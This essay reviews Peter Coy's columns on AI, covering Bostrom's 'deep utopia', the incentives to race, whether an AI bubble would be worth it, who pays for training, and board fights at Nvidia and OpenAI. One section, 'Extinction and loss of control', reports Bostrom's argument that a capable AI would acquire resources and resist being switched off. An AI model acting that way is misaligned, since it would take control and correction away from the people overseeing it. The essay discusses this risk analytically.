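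Bostrom calls the loss of paid work "shallow redundancy" and considers it the easier problem. He proposes a culture of leisure that would educate people for hobbies, art, sport, nature and conversation instead of employment. The harder problem is "deep redundancy," in which leisure becomes pointless by the same standard as work. People would not need to exercise if tiny robots could condition their bodies while they slept, or to study if AI could edit knowledge into their brains.

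Coy's example, child-rearing, is a case of deep redundancy. Parents mostly do it unpaid, so a machine that did it better would barely affect wages or unemployment, but it would take away what many people regard as the point of their lives.

Bostrom is still optimistic. He thinks life could be full of pleasure and beauty, and AI could set people absorbing challenges, which he calls "artificial purpose." Meaning is harder to supply. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must produce some value in the world, which people in deep utopia could no longer do. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton finds the discussion effective but incomplete, because Bostrom never explains how to weigh extra pleasure against missing meaning and doesn't systematically defend his own theory of meaning against its rivals.

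Chess offers some support for artificial purpose. Computers have been better than the best human players for decades, and millions of people still play. But nothing outside a chess game depends on it. A child's welfare matters in itself, so a parent who insisted on doing the job worse than a machine would be putting his own satisfaction ahead of the child's welfare. The best reply is that children may want their own parents, in which case no machine can do the whole job better, even if it is better at getting them to bed or helping with homework.

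Coy calls a world where AI is better at everything dystopian and Bostrom calls it utopian, though they may have different worlds in mind. Bostrom's people are rich, while the unemployed in Coy's column depend on the charity of "billionaires and trillionaires who own the means of intellectual production." Coy doesn't say in the column whether the world would still be dystopian if everyone had a share in the machines.

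### Extinction and loss of control

*Deep Utopia* also assumes that humanity survives. Bostrom had considered the alternative ten years earlier in *Superintelligence*, where he argued that a very capable system pursuing almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources and resist being switched off. If its goal conflicted with human interests, people might be unable to stop it. Hammerton describes the two books as moving from the existential threat of AI to the existentialist one.

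Models of wages are little help on this point. Korinek and Suh assume that the household collects whatever its machines earn, and Barnett's dividends and benefits likewise depend on people keeping their property and their governments. Someone who expects AI to escape human control rejects that premise, so a reassuring forecast about jobs does not address their fear.

People could also lose control to other people. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (Myerson, 2026), the Nobel-winning economist Roger Myerson warns that AI's economic benefits may come with a concentration of global power that undermines vital political institutions. Coy's trillionaires suggest a similar danger, although he presents them as a source of charity and not as rulers.

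### Whether humanity can decide not to race

Coy's remark that humanity has no reason to race is hard to dispute as a statement about what most people would want. But companies and governments decide whether to race, and each has to consider what its rivals will do.

Suppose two companies can either race to build AGI or hold back. Each would gain 3 if both held back and 1 if both raced, while a company that raced alone would gain 4 and leave its rival with nothing. Each company gains more by racing whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. So both race, and both end up with 1 instead of 3. Now suppose that racing alone would bring only 2, because AGI is dangerous even to whoever builds it first. Each company would then hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same. Whether developers have a real choice about racing depends on what they believe they would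 gain by building AGI first, and on whether they can check up on each other.

The record from 2023 is discouraging. In March an open letter asked AI labs for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. No leading lab announced one, and Elon Musk, who signed the letter, launched an AI company within months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, then went on building more powerful systems. A later petition on superintelligence warned of lost freedom and dignity as well as possible extinction. The news outlet Coda Story, which covered the petition, described a clash between people who want a democratic decision about superintelligence and enthusiasts who consider it inevitable.

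Customers add to the pressure in small ways. While covering a conference in San Francisco, Coy took three rides in driverless Waymo taxis. He found the smooth trips "haunting," but he still paid for the service.

A country can make some choices without its rivals' agreement. Korinek and Suh consider jobs that a society might reserve for people even when machines could do them, such as those of priests and judges, and find that enough of these could keep wages growing. They also find that slowing automation could bring workers large gains, but the country would give up a growing share of the output it could have had, which is hard to accept while a competitor speeds up. Myerson thinks that the need for caution is greatest in the leading nations, because they will adopt the technology first. Their lead also gives them more room to slow down. He looks for ways to encourage higher safety standards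 without formal regulation, which would help if they put reckless competitors at a disadvantage.

### Coy's post of November 2026

The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and posted it on November 20, 2026. By the next day, volunteers had verified the proof by computer, according to Quanta Books' *Essential Reading in the Age of Math 2.0* (2026).

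A few days later Coy published a Substack post called "How to Cope with Our Inferiority." According to Reletter's listing, it opens with his memory of an "enchanting" book on the hypothesis by Dan Rockmore, a mathematician at Dartmouth. The proof almost certainly prompted the post. In January 2025 Coy had written that machine superiority "may come," and the new title implies that some of it has arrived. But being worse than a machine at mathematics is far from being worse at everything, and the title alone doesn't establish that he has changed his mind about work.

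## Who pays for AI, who gains and what government should do

People who pay for a new technology rarely collect all the gains from it. The private return is the payer's gain as a percentage of the money spent. The social return is the same percentage calculated with everyone's gains and losses, including the payer's. Suppose a company spends $100 million developing software that reads X-rays and earns $10 million a year from it. Hospitals and patients gain another $12 million a year beyond what they pay, and rival firms that learn from the product gain $8 million a year. The private return is 10 percent a year and the social return is 30 percent.

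If investors insist on a return of at least 12 percent, nobody will build the software, although society would benefit greatly from it. This is the standard argument for subsidizing research. A similar gap between private and social returns discourages employers from training people. When outsiders bear some of the costs, the social return can fall below the private one, which is the standard argument for regulation. Coy has written about AI investment, training and a boardroom fight at an AI company, but he has not connected the three in this way.

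### Whether a bubble would be worth it

Many people worried in 2025 that investors were paying too much for AI companies. Coy (2025) replied in *Who Cares If AI Is a Bubble?*, a Free Press article dated October 15, that a boom that ends badly for investors often turns out fine for the public. A century ago there were more than 100 car companies. Most lost their investors' money, but a powerful industry emerged. Pets.com and eToys failed in the dot-com crash, while Amazon and eBay survived and proved that online shopping could thrive. Coy thinks AI is likely to follow the same pattern if it is as important as people think.

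To support this, he quotes Robert Atkinson, the president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, who told him that the social return on new technologies is usually two or three times the private return.

That ratio agrees with two well-known studies. In 1977 Edwin Mansfield and colleagues examined 17 industrial innovations and found a median return of 25 percent for the innovating firms and 56 percent for society. In 2013 Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen estimated that corporate research returned 21 percent to firms and 55 percent to society. About 30 percent of the innovations in Mansfield's study were like the cases Coy has in mind, where the firm would not have invested if it had known how little it would earn, but society still came out well ahead.

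But the ratio can't be applied to an investment that loses money, because multiplying a loss by three only gives a bigger loss. If investors put $100 billion into data centers and get back only $40 billion, the spending was worthwhile overall only if other people gained more than $60 billion. An average from past innovations can't establish that. Both studies also measured the returns to innovation, where much of the public gain comes from ideas that other firms can copy. A large part of AI spending goes on buildings, chips and electricity, which rivals would have to buy for themselves.

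Coy's dot-com example may also point to the wrong companies. According to Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles*, the money-losing investments that mattered in the 1990s were in telecommunications. Companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than anyone needed and went bankrupt, which left the next generation of internet businesses with a network that was practically free. This is a better argument for Coy's conclusion than Amazon's survival, since Amazon might have done as well without Pets.com. It is less clear that AI would leave behind anything as useful. Fiber laid in 1999 was still useful decades later, while AI chips become outdated within several years, though the buildings and power connections would last longer.

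The public also gained during the boom. In her article for the Bennett School of Public Policy, Diane Coyle credits the spread of broadband with about one percentage point of US growth in the late 1990s. In an economy of roughly $9 trillion, one year of that extra growth raised annual output by about $90 billion. Some of what investors lose in a crash is not lost to society, because the people who sold to them at the top keep the money.

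Coy goes too far, though, when he writes that the winners and losers among investors won't matter to the general public "except as entertainment value." How much investors' losses matter to the public depends heavily on who lent the money. Stratechery notes that the dot-com losses were mostly equity, so shareholders bore them, while the telecom losses involved a lot of debt. In the telecom boom, equipment makers lent startups money to buy their products and counted the sales as revenue. The startups then defaulted while the fiber lay unused, according to the journalist Derek Thompson, though he sees a strong case that AI is different. When borrowers default on a large scale, lenders cut back on loans to everybody, including businesses unconnected to the boom. US unemployment rose by about two percentage points after the dot-com crash and by about five in the housing crash of 2007–09, which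 involved far more debt.

Doctorow (2025) took a much darker view in *The real (economic) AI apocalypse is nigh*. An audience member at Cornell asked whether he meant that a third of the stock market was tied up in seven AI companies that had no way to become profitable, and that the bubble would take down the whole economy. He said yes. If those seven were the biggest technology companies, the claim about profits was wrong, because Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet were already making enormous profits. But the concentration is still a problem for Coy's argument, because much of the public is invested too. If those seven companies lost half their value and nothing else changed, someone with $120,000 of retirement savings in a broad index fund would lose $20,000.

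Harm to outsiders could reduce the social return further. The Stanford economist Charles Jones told SIEPR, the university's economic policy institute, that AI developers acknowledge the technology could be more important than electricity and more dangerous than nuclear weapons. A hypothetical $100 million project might have a social return of 30 percent but also a 1 percent chance each year of doing $3 billion of damage to other people. The damage would average $30 million a year, which cancels the social return. The private return stays at 10 percent unless the company has to pay for the damage.

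This is why Coy's condition for a bubble to have been worth it, that AI be as important as people think, isn't enough. Matthew Yglesias observed in his newsletter Slow Boring in September 2026 that from an investor's viewpoint, the people most worried about AI and the people most excited about it are making the same prediction, since both expect it to be enormously powerful. AI also has to be good for people. Coy comes close to saying this when he writes that how people use all that AI capacity will matter.

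Atkinson also used the ratio to dismiss as "ridiculous" the idea that "a few gazillionaires will dominate AI," but the ratio doesn't support that conclusion either. In the X-ray example, the $20 million that goes to outsiders might be spread over two million patients at $10 each, while five founders share the other $10 million. The public gains twice as much in total as the founders, but the founders still become rich and powerful. Nine months earlier, Coy himself had imagined the unemployed living on the charity of trillionaires. He introduces Atkinson's view with "Indeed," so he seems to have become less worried about this, or at least to have left it aside.

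A month after Coy's article, Cowen (2025), another Free Press columnist, questioned whether there was a bubble. In *Is AI a Bubble?*, he called it "premature" to write off AI valuations and pointed out that Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, had just bought more than 17.8 million shares of Google's parent, Alphabet, for $4.3 billion. The purchase is weak evidence about AI, because Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising and would probably survive an AI crash. Cowen also noted that Google's share price was near its record, but share prices are always high in a bubble. His caution has held up better than his evidence, because AI spending had not collapsed by November 2026, when Nvidia reported that its quarterly revenue had doubled in a year.

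If there is a bubble, the usual argument for subsidies gets weaker. Governments subsidize innovation because investors ignore the gains to other people and so spend too little, but overexcited investors may already be spending enough or too much. Governments would do better to watch how much of the boom banks and insurers are financing, because that will largely determine who gets hurt.

### Who pays for training

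In his January 2025 column, Coy writes that people will need a lot more education and training to avoid being displaced by AI, and that "a big question" is who will pay for it. Employers fear that workers will take their new skills to a competitor, and workers may not have the money.

Suppose an employer spends $10,000 teaching a woman to use AI, and this raises her output by $6,000 a year. If she stays for five years at the same pay, the employer gets back $30,000. If a rival hires her after one year by offering $5,000 more, the employer has recovered only $6,000 and loses $4,000. The training was still a good investment for society, since she goes on producing the extra $6,000 a year for the rival.

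Employers' fear of losing workers they have trained does not by itself cause a shortage of training. Gary Becker, a Nobel-winning economist, pointed out in the 1960s that workers have good reason to pay for skills they can use anywhere, for example by accepting lower wages while they learn. A shortage arises when workers can't afford to do that and no bank will lend against their future pay. Coy's argument depends on this lack of money and credit, though he mentions it only briefly.

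Junior jobs are the most common way to learn on low pay, and AI may be making them scarcer. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) says he believes that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the White House Council of Economic Advisers did with a staff of about 35 when he ran it. If he had to choose between 20 current and future PhDs and today's AI systems, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose the AI. Many of his friends and former colleagues disliked the remark. The council is an unusual office, and he accepts that reproducing its old work is different from deciding what it should do in future. Still, an employer who makes this choice saves money now and leaves somebody else to train the next generation of senior economists. That makes the case for public support stronger than it was when Coy wrote his column.

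To indicate how much training might be necessary, Coy quotes Erik Brynjolfsson, who wrote in 2022 that for each dollar spent on machine learning, companies "may need to spend nine dollars on intangible human capital." The number probably comes from earlier research on computers, in which Brynjolfsson and others found that the stock market valued companies as if each dollar of computers came with about nine dollars of assets that didn't appear in the accounts, such as skilled staff and better ways of organizing work. If so, only part of the nine dollars is training in the ordinary sense. The research also shows what accompanied successful computer use, not what a company must spend to achieve it. Taken literally, the ratio would mean that $100 billion of AI purchases required $900 billion of spending on people, or about 3 percent of a year's US output.

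Brynjolfsson concluded that governments should provide the training directly or give companies incentives to do so. Coy reports this recommendation as Brynjolfsson's and doesn't object to it, but he doesn't say what it should cost or which option he prefers. The choice matters because a tax credit would go partly to companies that were going to train their workers anyway. A public program avoids that waste, but officials have to guess which skills employers will want.

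Coy also doesn't discuss whether retraining works, and the record is mixed. The research firm Mathematica evaluated the main US federal job programs for the Labor Department in a large randomized trial and found that access to government-funded training did little for people's earnings over the next 30 months. Lawrence Katz, whose work Coy cited in 2013, later reviewed, with three colleagues, randomized trials of programs that screened applicants and prepared low-wage workers for specific jobs in industries that were hiring. Those programs raised earnings by about a tenth to a third.

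The money should probably go to programs designed around particular employers and jobs. But that is hard to do if AI is changing which jobs will exist, and the results for low-wage workers in those trials may not apply to a displaced accountant in her fifties. If AI gets better at the new job as quickly as it did at the old one, retraining will only postpone the problem.

### Regulation, taxes and corporate boards

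No article by Coy can be found on AI safety rules, legal liability for AI, competition among AI companies, taxes on AI or robots, or OpenAI's governance crisis of November 2023.

On December 3, 2025, The Free Press published Coy's article on "Trump Accounts," which are meant to build savings for children. Its title and summary don't mention AI, but the policy could affect who gains from the technology. Coy complained that middle-class families would find it hard to make the most of the accounts. If machines took over much of the work, giving everybody shares in companies would be one way to replace lost wages, but the accounts are far too small for that. The government puts in $1,000 for each child born from 2025 through 2028, which would grow to about $3,400 by age 18 at an optimistic 7 percent a year after inflation.

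Coy's one known piece on how an AI company is run is a Substack post from late November 2026, "Wait, Jensen Huang Is Back??" Huang had left as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, less than two weeks before. Coy opens by saying that he has covered a lot of boardroom upheavals "but never one like this," according to the listing at Reletter. He describes the departure as a resignation. Tian (2026) instead reports in the Fortune article *Nvidia's board ousted Jensen Huang for a "lack of candor"* that the directors forced Huang out and brought him back twelve days later. Tian quotes Jeffrey Sonnenfeld of Yale, who has studied boards for five decades, as saying he has never seen a weaker one.

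A stronger board would have been better for Nvidia's shareholders but might not have done much for anyone else. Directors of an ordinary company look after the private return to its owners. OpenAI, by contrast, had a nonprofit board with a duty to humanity and the power to overrule investors. In November 2023 that board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, also over a lack of candor. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. If even directors with an explicit duty to the public can't keep such a decision in place, the case for outside rules on AI companies is stronger.
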